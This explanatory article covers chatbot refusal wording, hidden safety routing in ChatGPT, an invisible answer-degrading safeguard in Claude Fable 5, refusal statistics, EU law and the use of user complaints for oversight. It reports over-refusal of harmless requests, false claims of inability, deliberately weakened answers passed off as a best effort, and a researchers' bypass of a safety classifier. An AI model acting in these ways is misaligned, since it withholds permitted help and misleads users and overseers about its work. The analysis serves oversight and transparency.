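Suppose, with invented scores, that a full answer including a deadly dose gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets a reward of 0.1. The party scene with an invented poison might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.7. Because both extremes get low rewards, training pushes the model toward the most useful reply that is still safe.

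The helpfulness score also gives credit for "transparent, well-reasoned refusals". But the scoring models are given only the request and the final reply, so they can check whether a reason sounds sensible but have no direct evidence of whether it was the model's actual reason. The description of general guidance doesn't require the model to mention what it has left out, but GPT-5 does so in its reply to the fireworks request, which the paper prints as an example. The reply opens by listing the details it won't give, says they could enable harmful use, and offers other help, such as a checklist of questions for suppliers.

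To test the method, OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers compared the models' replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behavior, with three to five reviewers per comparison. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 percent. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's replies safe, and 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, although those two models differ in many other ways.

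When safe-completion models made mistakes, the mistakes were usually less serious. On prompts about biological risks, an automatic grader rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

The automatic helpfulness scores are less convincing. They rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but the scale gives any bare refusal the lowest score, so a model can score higher by adding safety advice or alternatives even if nobody finds them useful. The human reviews are better evidence of usefulness, but the reviewers were judging replies to other people's requests. They answered questions about safety, helpfulness and the balance between the two, and their answers can't establish whether a reader would notice what the model had withheld.

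### Reasons that pass judgement

Giving a reason can create a new problem if it sounds like an accusation. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) found that chatbot refusals tend to open with an apology and then raise the moral stakes, advising users about what is "important" and "not appropriate".

Newer models rarely apologize when they refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, which tested 16 models on 200 harmful requests each, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90 percent of refusals. By early 2026 the figure was between 0 and 4 percent. Across all the models, 55 percent of refusals offered help with something else, and 39 percent actually provided an alternative. Even when the request was about suicide or self-harm, around 40 percent of refusals described it as wrong. The paper contrasts this with clinical guidance,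 which recommends a nonjudgemental attitude.

Expressions of concern can also imply a judgement about the user. Some replies to violent requests suggested that the user see a mental health professional about thoughts of harming others. That may help someone who has such thoughts, but a novelist would probably take it as a diagnosis.

These refusals mostly give ethical reasons, which place responsibility differently from policy reasons. "Helping to poison someone would be wrong" implies that the party host is a possible poisoner, while "Our rules forbid giving a deadly dose, even in fiction" attributes the restriction to the company and implies nothing about the host's character. Users can also check a policy reason against the published rules, but models seldom give policy reasons.

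Citing policy might have a drawback, since "our rules forbid it" fits the belief that rules are holding back a chatbot's "true self". *You Shouldn't Have Asked* examined replies but not how readers reacted to them, so it can't show which reason people would accept more readily. Its requests were also all harmful, and judgemental wording is probably harder to accept when the request is innocent.

### The incentive to present a rule as an inability

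A provider that wanted to avoid complaints could drop both kinds of reason and have its chatbot claim it lacks the ability to help. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, found evidence that this might work. Pasch analyzed 49,938 single-prompt comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two models and pick the better reply or declare a tie.

| Type of reply | Won, all comparisons | Won, against an ordinary reply |
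|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 36% | not applicable |
| Refusal for a technical reason | 16% | 13% |
| Refusal for an ethical reason | 8% | 4% |

Pasch estimated that a technical refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning by 21 percentage points and an ethical refusal by about 37, after adjusting for the models involved and for the replies' length and similarity to the prompt.

A program sorted the refusals by their text, with 88 percent accuracy on a test set. It had no information about their real causes, so it would have counted a refusal as technical if the model had presented a rule as an inability. Sorting by text suits the question of what a provider could gain by changing the wording. But the two kinds of refusal answered different requests, which complicates the comparison. A typical technical refusal answered a request for the current price of gold, and people may accept that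 a model has no live data. Many ethical refusals must have seemed pointless, because OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged 70 percent of the prompts behind them. Examples included lighthearted jokes and cheating in video games.

Ethical refusals won 11 percent of the time when the tool had flagged the prompt and 7 percent when it hadn't. So people's dislike of ethical refusals depends partly on what they asked for. Changing "our rules forbid this" to "I'm unable to do this" for the same request might gain a provider less than the gap between 8 and 16 percent suggests. On the other hand, Arena users could often see another model do the task the first one said it couldn't. Someone using a single chatbot has no such comparison and may find a false claim of inability easier to believe.

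Competition adds to the pressure. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used similar comparisons to estimate how refusals affect which model users choose. Proprietary models gave better replies but refused more, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. To win back users who make such requests, a company can refuse less, improve the help it does give, or make its refusals more agreeable. The last option is probably the cheapest, and it doesn't require the wording to be true.

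Pasch's data also suggest an honest way to reduce users' dislike of refusals. Some replies attempted the task but openly mentioned an ethical concern, as when a model said it did not encourage gambling and then supplied the betting formula. These won 27 percent of comparisons with ordinary replies, while ethical refusals won 4 percent. They usually withheld less than open partial help would, so the 27 percent figure doesn't directly apply to such help. It does suggest that users mainly penalize the missing answer, not the mention of a limit. Longer ethical refusals also did better, by 9 points for each standard deviation in length, and so did those closer to the subject of the prompt, though by less than 2 points. A company could respond by explaining its refusals more fully or just by making them longer.

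### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

Both companies publish rules for how their models should behave, and these discourage false claims of inability. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) bars the assistant by default from misleading users, either by making statements it knows are untrue or by withholding something that would materially change their understanding. The assistant may still keep some information private, such as a developer's instructions.

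The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons for declining, but should make clear that it is declining. It should not deliver a weaker result while pretending to do its best. Even when a business that uses Claude restricts what Claude may discuss, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

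A bare refusal can satisfy both sets of rules, because withholding a reason isn't the same as giving a false one. Silent partial help, the best-received alternative in *Let Them Down Easy!*, conflicts with Anthropic's rule if the chatbot presents the vague answer as its best effort. It also breaks OpenAI's rule if knowing about the omission would change how the user understood the reply. "I'm not able to help with that" is harder to judge, because a company can defend it as true in the sense that the model's training prevents it from answering, even if most users take it to mean that the product lacks a feature. The OpenAI rules quoted in *SpecEval* call for "a brief statement of inability", which users could misunderstand in the same way.

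OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow its transparency principles but does not require them to, saying the principles may not make sense in every case. It adds that people can always get a transparent experience from its own products. This is little help to a customer of the airline whose assistant discusses only flights, because the customer may not know which company's model the assistant uses.

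Published rules also describe what a company intends, and models don't always comply. *SpecEval* audited 16 models against their developers' own rules. The best Anthropic model scored an average of 84 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79 percent. OpenAI's models did better at avoiding judgemental refusals. Those models and rules are from 2025 or earlier. An auditor can find a lecture by reading the reply, but to find a false reason, they also need to know what caused the refusal.

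### Making the stated reason true

A chatbot can give an accurate reason only if whatever writes the message has information about the cause. When a classifier stops a request, the product can show a fixed notice the company wrote for that case, such as "An automatic check stopped this request. It sometimes stops harmless ones." A fallback needs its own notice.

Refusals that come from training are harder to explain because no separate program records the decision. The company can train the model to name what it is leaving out, then test the explanation by repeating the request with and without that detail. If the model's stated reason is the deadly dose, but it still refuses the scene with an invented poison, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. When testing can't establish the cause, "I won't help with this, and I can't reliably tell you why" is at least accurate.

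The common objection that precise reasons help people get round the rules is a good argument against publishing the exact words or scores that trigger a classifier, but a much weaker one against naming the kind of detail that is off limits. Someone who wants a deadly dose learns little from hearing that the chatbot won't give one, while the party host learns that it will help with the rest of the scene. Some users will then ask for the invented poison, and the company should want them to.

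### Reasons that explain nothing

Users can be content with an uninformative reason. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues had someone ask people at a photocopier to let them go first. For five pages, 60 percent agreed when the person gave no reason, and 94 percent agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. But 93 percent also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a photocopier.

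The empty reason stopped working when the favor was larger. When the request was to copy 20 pages, 24 percent of people agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none, compared with 42 percent of those who heard that the person was in a rush. If the same is true of refusals, an empty reason may satisfy someone with a trivial request but not someone who badly needs the answer.

In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested the idea on a software prototype that recommended what to eat. They divided 30 people into three groups, who saw no explanation, a real one or an empty one. The groups that saw real and empty explanations reported similar levels of trust. With so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it shows that empty explanations might work in software, but not that they work as well as real ones.

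The chatbot equivalent of the photocopier reason is "I can't help with this because it falls outside what I can help with." "For safety reasons" is only slightly better. The party host could get that explanation whether the murder, the real poison, the dose or a classifier's mistake caused the refusal. A useful reason rules out some of these causes, and so changes what the user would sensibly do next.

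### A trial that separates informing from placating

A refusal message informs users if it helps more of them identify the true cause of the refusal. If it only makes them more satisfied, it placates them. To tell which a message does, a company has to measure both users' satisfaction and how many of them identify the cause correctly.

Suppose a company runs a trial with 1,500 volunteers, each of whom has just met a refusal whose cause the company knows. It assigns them at random to three groups of 500. In each group, a rule caused 300 of the refusals, a classifier's mistake caused 100, and a missing capability, such as being unable to open a file, caused 100. The groups see different messages:

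- Plain: "I can't help with that."
- Friendly: "I'm not able to do that yet, but I'd love to help with something else!"
- Specific: a sentence that states the actual cause.

Everyone then rates their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and says what they think caused the refusal. The invented results are as follows.

| Message | Average satisfaction | Named the true cause | Didn't know | Named a wrong cause |
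|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.4 | 225 (45%) | 125 (25%) | 150 (30%) |
| Friendly | 3.1 | 140 (28%) | 30 (6%) | 330 (66%) |
| Specific | 2.9 | 350 (70%) | 50 (10%) | 100 (20%) |

A company that measured only satisfaction would choose the friendly message. But with that message, the share of people who correctly identified the cause of the refusal was 17 percentage points lower than with the plain one (the results are consistent with a drop of 11 to 23 points). The friendly message also more than doubled the number of people with a wrong explanation. That is worse than leaving them unsure, because people who believe a feature is missing may wait for an update that will never come, when they may have investigated if they were unsure. With the specific message, satisfaction was 0.2 points lower, but two and a half times as many people had the right explanation.

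The results also need breaking down by the true cause.

| True cause | Plain | Friendly | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule (300 people per group) | 55% correct | 15% correct | 70% correct |
| A classifier's mistake (100) | 20% correct | 15% correct | 60% correct |
| A missing capability (100) | 40% correct | 80% correct | 80% correct |

The friendly message did well on refusals caused by missing capabilities only because it always gives that explanation. If missing capabilities had caused 400 of the 500 refusals and rules the other 100, the same percentages would have given the friendly message an overall score of 67 percent and the plain message 43 percent. The company might then have concluded that the friendly message informed people, although it still misled most of those who were refused because of a rule.

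This breakdown depends on knowing which refusals came from a real inability. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) points out that many existing classifications of refusals cover only what a model should not do, not what it cannot do. The company would have to record both, using classifier logs, product records and repeated requests. It should exclude refusals whose cause it can't establish, and report how many it excluded.

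People could also get the question right just by repeating the message. To check whether they understood it, the company should first have them explain the refusal in their own words, and can then ask them to predict what would happen if they changed the request. A party host who has understood the rule should expect the chatbot to write the scene with an invented poison, and the company can send that request several times to see whether the prediction is right.

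A fourth group could see an uninformative reason that matches the specific message in length and tone. If this group were as satisfied as the people who saw the true cause, the presence of a reason would be enough to explain the gain in satisfaction. The specific message would still be the better choice if it helped more people name the cause. The company should also record how many refusals each person has received, because in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, reasons raised satisfaction much less when refusals were frequent.

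The friendly message is false for 400 of the 500 people who see it, so a company should not test it on unsuspecting customers. The company can test the message on volunteers who know some messages may be inaccurate, and tell them the true cause of the refusal afterwards. If a similar message is already in the product, the company can keep it for the comparison group and show other users a more accurate one.

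## Deciding whether safeguards are visible to users

The wording of a refusal matters only if the user sees one. A company can instead hand a message to another model without notice, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in 2025, or use an invisible safeguard to weaken the reply, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Both companies had published something about the measure beforehand, but users still felt deceived.

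### ChatGPT's safety routing

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through its reply. This would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected". The announcement did not mention whether users would see a notice.

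On September 27, users reported that ChatGPT was redirecting their messages, citing technical data from the service that named the model behind each reply. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges and found that a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety" had answered some messages meant for GPT-5, including several that showed no distress. For example, GPT-5 answered "Distil that last reply for me", but the safety model answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" (Nexus was Lex's name for the chatbot). Lex concluded that OpenAI was policing emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

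Other users had less specific theories. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "secret safety routers" and called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". Many paying users thought they were getting a worse product than the one they had selected, and they could not turn the routing off.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on September 28 in a statement that the software developer and blogger Simon Willison reproduced in full (Willison, 2025).

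| | Announced on September 2 | Inferred by users | Confirmed on September 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a switch | Some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress | Affection, questions about the chatbot's persona, possibly illegal requests | "Sensitive and emotional topics" |
| Which model takes over | A reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking | "gpt-5-chat-safety" and at least one other | A reasoning model, or a GPT-5 designed for these topics |
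| How long it lasts | Not mentioned | One message at a time | One message at a time |
| What the user learns | Not mentioned | Nothing | The model's name, if the user asks |

Users were right that ChatGPT was switching models and that distress was not the only trigger. The Decoder reports that others confirmed similar results. But the technical data showed only which model was used, not why ChatGPT switched, so Lex's account of the motive is a guess. Lex reports only one pair of "distil" messages, with no repeats, and the router may have reacted to something earlier in the conversation. No one showed that the safety model was worse for people in distress, whom OpenAI meant it to help.

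A reasonable argument for switching quietly in this case is that someone in a crisis might take "We have moved you to a safety model" as a rejection, much as some people felt judged or watched when a chatbot refused to discuss their mental health. OpenAI didn't give this reason in either statement. A small label with the model's name would also carry less of that risk than such a message. Naming the model on request helps only users who already suspect a switch.

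OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 3 update to the default model reduced unsatisfactory replies about distress and similar subjects by 65 to 80 percent. This suggests that OpenAI's model handled these conversations better after the update, but not that the improvement depended on keeping users uninformed.

### Claude Fable 5's invisible safeguard

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of vetted partners. In its launch post, Anthropic said classifiers would check requests to Fable for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. A flagged request would go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would see a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

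Another new safeguard, which the post did not mention, covered "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic described it only in the model's system card, a 319-page document about safety and capabilities. The original passage, preserved in Willison (2026), gives three examples of such work: systems for a model's initial training, infrastructure for training across many computers, and the design of AI chips. For these requests, Anthropic would limit Fable's effectiveness instead of having it hand over to another model, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

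The passage names three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors change the numbers inside the model as it runs, to push its behavior in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights that can change how the model responds. With all three, the reply appears to the user to come from Fable as usual.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, an early post that drew attention to the system card passage, at one point misstates the traffic figure as 0.03 percent of developers. The revised passage no longer gives an estimate.

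The safeguard against frontier development is easy to confuse with the one against distillation, because both concern competitors. Distillation means collecting one model's outputs to train another. A company could do that by asking Fable millions of ordinary questions about history or cooking. An engineer who asks Fable to fix a fault in a training system may not intend to train a model on its answers. Anthropic made fallbacks for distillation visible from the start and hid only the safeguard against frontier development.

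The reaction was fierce and quick. Late on June 10, Anthropic announced that these requests would also fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the new behavior on June 11.

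By then, people had formed a theory about Anthropic's motives because of the secrecy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told followers that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had worked at Anthropic, joked that Fable would become "a bit dumb" when someone asked for help with AI for Alzheimer's research. Anthropic had not listed medical research under this safeguard, but researchers could not check what it covered.

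### Why a company might hide a safeguard

Anthropic's best argument for hiding safeguards is that people can probe visible ones. Someone who wants forbidden help sends a request, sees that it triggers a fallback, changes a few words and tries again. Each notice reveals a little more about where the limit is. The company then has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones.

Anthropic said, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, that invisible safeguards "can be targeted more narrowly", so it could release Fable quickly with very few false positives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts this logic but calls the decision a serious mistake. If the safeguard worked as Anthropic described, most users would have been better off with it than with a broad, visible one, at least if they never heard of it.

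Fable's visible safeguards caught some harmless requests. On June 10, a reporter for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus. By publication, Fable was answering the question normally. Visibility only partly explains such mistakes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately blocks some cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable than for earlier models because Fable was more capable.

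Hiding the safeguard also makes probing slower, but not impossible. If the safeguard lowered the success rate on a programming task from 80 to 60 percent, someone repeating the task would need about 160 attempts to detect the difference. With a visible notice, one attempt shows whether that request triggered the safeguard. A determined competitor might run 160 attempts, but an ordinary developer who got one disappointing answer probably would not.

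A company can also make probing expensive by charging for blocked requests. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic charges for some requests that a classifier blocks before Claude answers, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks. The charge applies to requests blocked for biology, distillation or frontier development. This is unfair to someone whose harmless request triggers the classifier, but at least that person knows about the block and can complain.

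According to the same page, these three categories had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. They include frontier development, whose safeguard Anthropic had made visible three months earlier. The page gives no rates and doesn't compare the visible safeguard with the original hidden version, so the change may still have increased false positives. But the ranking suggests that a visible safeguard can become less crude than Fable's were at launch.

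### How a rare safeguard makes every poor answer suspect

Ready trains small AI models for a travel app. Ready wrote that when Claude gives bad advice about one of them, Claude may be confused, the problem may have no solution, or a hidden restriction may have weakened the answer. The original card gave examples of restricted work but no clear boundary. Ready's work was probably not restricted, but a developer in that position couldn't be sure.

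The chance that the safeguard is to blame depends heavily on who is asking. Let w be the share of a user's requests that the safeguard weakens, and b the share of other requests that get a poor answer anyway. If every weakened answer is poor, the share of poor answers that come from weakened requests is

w / (w + (1 − w) × b).

Suppose that 5 percent of ordinary answers are poor and that the safeguard weakens the answers to 0.05 percent of requests, slightly more than Anthropic estimated. Out of 100,000 requests, 50 then get weakened answers and about 4,998 others get poor answers anyway. The safeguard causes only about 1 percent of the poor answers, so a typical user who blames it for one is almost certainly wrong.

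| Share of requests weakened | Share of poor answers that come from them |
|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.6% |
| 0.05% | 1% |
| 3% | 38% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 30% | 90% |

The lower rows are realistic for some organizations. If all the weakened requests came from 0.1 percent of organizations, and those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would weaken 30 percent of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, it would weaken 3 percent. A team that builds training systems would then have good reason to suspect the safeguard whenever Claude did badly.

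These figures assume that every weakened answer is noticeably poor. If only half are, the share for someone with 20 percent of requests affected falls from 83 to 71 percent. The larger problem is that users don't know which row of the table applies to them. A small app developer and a team at a large AI laboratory see the same ordinary-looking replies, and neither can work out from the company's overall average how often the safeguard affects their own work.

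Mowshowitz argues that suspicion does more damage than the safeguard. If 3 percent of requests made people worry about hidden interference, that would be worse than a visible fallback on 0.3 percent. Both figures are illustrations, since nobody measured how many people worried. But many people replying on social media confidently claimed that the true rate was much higher than Anthropic's estimate, and most had no way to test this.

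Fable costs about twice as much as Opus, so a user whose answer was secretly weakened would also have paid the higher price for it. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov sums up the complaint as "Premium rates for degraded output." When Claude's apps visibly fall back to Opus, Anthropic charges Opus rates for the new reply. The user can also reword the request, try another product or report a mistake.

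Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* raises a different objection. Anthropic had added a system around its model that could make the model break its constitution's rule against passing off weaker work as its best. Forethought says a company could use the same technique to make a chatbot less honest on one subject or less helpful to one group of people, but it doesn't claim that anyone has done either.

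Mowshowitz replies to such critics that all AI companies already restrict their models in ways users can't see, because training suppresses some kinds of answers. This is true, but outsiders can study that suppression by sending the model many requests. Tests from an ordinary account may never trigger a safeguard that depends on who is asking or on what the company suspects.

On balance, the arguments favor telling users that a safeguard has acted and which broad subject triggered it, while keeping the exact thresholds secret. The company loses some protection against probing, but users who believe it has no other hidden measures no longer have to suspect sabotage whenever they get a bad answer. Anthropic will now find it harder to convince users of that. Nathan Lambert, who studies open AI models, welcomed the change in a note added to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*,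 but said it did not fully repair the broken trust.

### The effect on independent tests

Researchers who test a model need to know which model they are testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that even Fable's visible fallbacks made this difficult. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable fell back to Opus on about 8 percent of the tasks in its main index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the testers reported refusals on about 35 percent of tasks.

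How evaluators count blocked questions can greatly change a model's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the firm Vals AI gave Fable 93.18 percent when Opus answered the questions Fable refused. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, Fable scored 55.56 percent and fell from second place to 94th. The first score reflects what a customer gets with the fallback to Opus switched on, and the second reflects the service without it. Neither measures what Fable could do if its safeguards let it answer everything.

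Because the fallbacks left a record, Vals AI could publish both scores and readers could see why they differed. With an invisible safeguard, the testers would have had only one score, based on an unexplained mix of normal and weakened answers. The distortion would have been greatest in tests of how well Fable can help build AI systems. Outsiders use such tests to judge how quickly AI might speed up its own development, the danger Anthropic cited as its reason for the safeguard.

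A program can also miss a notice that is visible to a person. Claude Code recorded each fallback in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which answers came from Opus. When a request is blocked, Anthropic's API by default returns only a reason and a category, with no answer. This is less convenient but harder to overlook, so a company needs to choose the form of its notices for each way people use the product.

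### What 5 percent of sessions means

Anthropic's launch figure for visible fallbacks, fewer than 5 percent of sessions, can also mislead. If each session had an independent 5 percent chance of a fallback, the chance of at least one in ten sessions would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A user who sees one in the first week could reasonably feel that they had been led to expect something rarer.

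The risk is uneven across users. If the same 5 percent of users got a fallback in every session, because they were biologists or security researchers, the other 95 percent would never see one. If fallbacks were spread as thinly as possible, half of all users would each get exactly one fallback in ten sessions. The same average can mean a minor nuisance for many people or a nearly useless product for a few, so a company should also publish the share of users affected and the rate for the most affected groups.

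Sessions also differ in length. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, notes that a 5 percent fallback rate is comfortable for short questions but less so for a job that runs on its own for eight hours. If every request carries the same small risk and 5 percent of ordinary ten-request sessions trigger a fallback, a job with 200 requests would have a 64 percent chance of triggering at least one.

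In a test in Anthropic's system card, 20.9 percent of Fable's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, triggered a fallback, after which Opus did the rest of the task. Fable scored 84.3 percent, compared with 88.0 for Mythos 5 and 82.7 for Opus 4.8. Some of these tasks probably resemble hacking more than everyday programming does, so this high fallback rate doesn't apply to all developers.

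### Retuning and appeals

A correct explanation of a fallback can soon become outdated, because Anthropic has changed the classifiers several times. On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable and Mythos after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models. It restored Fable on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company acknowledged that this classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine programming.

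In biology, by contrast, a change in August cut blocks by about 85 percent, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A student who used to get 20 blocks a month would now expect about three. Requests about virology, toxicology and drug design can still trigger a fallback, so a professional in one of those fields may have noticed much less improvement than the student.

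Newer models have their own settings. Claude Opus 5 also passes requests to Opus 4.8 when Anthropic flags them as cybersecurity risks, but less often than Fable 5 did, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Forum advice from June about what triggers "Claude" may therefore be wrong by August, even for the same model. Companies could help by dating each change, as Anthropic's help page does for the biology classifier.

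The help page also explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. This corrects many users' assumption that a word they typed triggered the block. Someone who asks for a summary of a harmless-looking folder may trigger a fallback because of a document they have never opened.

After a fallback, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation then stays with Opus unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the original request is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

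Anthropic tells users that editing the earlier message "often helps". This makes rewording a normal part of using the product, as DreamStudio's help page did for blurred images. It also leaves users guessing which edits Anthropic considers clarification and which it considers attempts to get round the safeguard.

People who believe that a block was a mistake have a few further options:

- They can report it through "Send feedback". Anthropic says such reports help it to narrow the safeguards, but the page promises no reply to the individual user.
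- People who do defensive cybersecurity work can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which covers the Opus models and not Fable.
- Biology researchers were to get a trusted access program. At launch, Anthropic planned to admit only a small number from selected organizations.

None of these is an ordinary appeal, in which someone reviews a particular decision and tells the user the result. Reviewing every blocked message would be slow and expensive, and few people would wait days for an answer about protein. Individual review makes more sense when repeated blocks prevent someone from doing their job. If a safeguard is invisible, users can't contest its decisions even through the feedback button, because they don't know about them.

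### What a published system prompt can show

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025. A user who suspects that a company has told its chatbot to avoid a subject can look for the instruction there. Reporters can compare versions to see when an instruction was added.

System prompts can make a real difference to how a model handles sensitive conversations. Anthropic's system card reports that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier ones, and that changes to the Claude app's system prompt largely fixed this. People who used the same model through another company's product would not automatically have received those changes. They would need to see that company's prompt to understand the difference, and most businesses keep their prompts private.

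Publishing a prompt wouldn't have exposed the safeguard that Anthropic hid. Prompt modification could add text only to flagged requests, and steering vectors and fine-tuning work outside the prompt. Users also can't learn about the classifiers from a published prompt. If they find no relevant instruction in it, they can rule out only one possible cause of a refusal.

Forethought therefore proposes a "system spec" describing how the whole product behaves, including any measures around the model. It also suggests that companies pledge not to use undisclosed measures that degrade answers under certain conditions, and that employees should feel free to expose violations. Forethought admits that these pledges offer rather weak protection and says outside verification should eventually follow. Still, a company that hid such a measure after making the pledge would be breaking a promise, not just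 making a questionable product decision.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has no general requirement to tell chatbot users why a request was refused or which model answered it. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A user who knows that Claude is a chatbot already has this information, even when a request moves from Fable to Opus, because both are AI systems.

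The Act gives more to businesses that build on a model. Article 53 requires makers of general-purpose models to give these businesses documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limits. Keeping a safeguard secret from everyone would be hard to reconcile with this duty. Anthropic could argue that its original system card disclosed the measure in general terms, and Article 53 doesn't require a notice each time such a measure takes effect.

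The Act sets stricter rules for high-risk uses such as selecting job applicants. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed these rules to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Even then, the rules will not help most chatbot users, because an ordinary conversation is not a high-risk use. The required information about a system's limits also goes mainly to the business using the system.

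Consumer law offers a more promising argument. Under the EU's Digital Content Directive, a company that changes a digital service during a contract needs a valid reason stated in the contract and must clearly inform the consumer. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse, the company must give the consumer advance notice, and the consumer can usually end the contract. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also forbids companies from hiding information an average consumer needs to decide whether to buy.

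A subscriber who paid to use GPT-4o and got replies from a different model could cite both directives. Lex made a similar argument under Australian consumer law. OpenAI could answer that it had announced the routing on September 2 and that a few redirected messages made little difference to the service. How a court would decide is uncertain. These directives protect consumers, so they would have done little to help the companies that Anthropic's hidden safeguard mainly affected.

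The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users reasons when they remove a post, make it less visible or suspend an account because of illegal content or a breach of their terms. The rule covers shadowbanning on social media, but it fits chatbots poorly. A chatbot that declines to write something has not restricted anything the user posted, and whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is open to dispute. A user whose account is suspended has a better claim to an explanation than one who is refused a single answer.

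## Using what users report for oversight

In oversight, people inside and outside a company notice, report and correct what its chatbot does. Users exposed ChatGPT's hidden routing even though they could only guess at OpenAI's motive. Their complaints were useful because they named the model behind each reply, which other people could check. A complaint can help oversight even when the user's explanation is wrong, as long as whoever receives it separates what happened from why the user thinks it happened.

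### From a complaint to a test

Companies need user complaints because their own tests miss some faults. When Claude's replies got worse in 2025, Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the faults right away, and The Decoder reports that engineers identified them only after numerous complaints. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal tests also failed to show that telling Claude Code to keep its replies short would lower their quality.

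Suppose a user wrote that April, "Anthropic is short of computing power, so Claude keeps forgetting what I told it." The user's explanation is unproven, but the observation that Claude was forgetting things was correct. An employee who knew the company was not rationing computing power might have dismissed the whole message and missed a real bug.

Staff should therefore sort complaints by symptom, product and date before looking at what users blame. This would have helped in 2025, when several bugs overlapped. In a statement quoted by InfoQ, Anthropic said that each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to any single cause.

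The next step is to look for independent reports of the same problem. Ten people who each met the same refusal before anyone posted about it provide more evidence than a hundred people who share one screenshot, because the hundred are all repeating a single observation. Staff can check the dates and ask people whether they had already heard about the problem.

Staff also need a baseline for the number of reports. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose public systems that collect reports about an AI product and analyze them for patterns over time. They contrast two American databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint to the bank, which must respond, but the researchers know of no enforcement or new law that came from patterns in the complaints. Officials who run the vaccine database VAERS look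 for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine.

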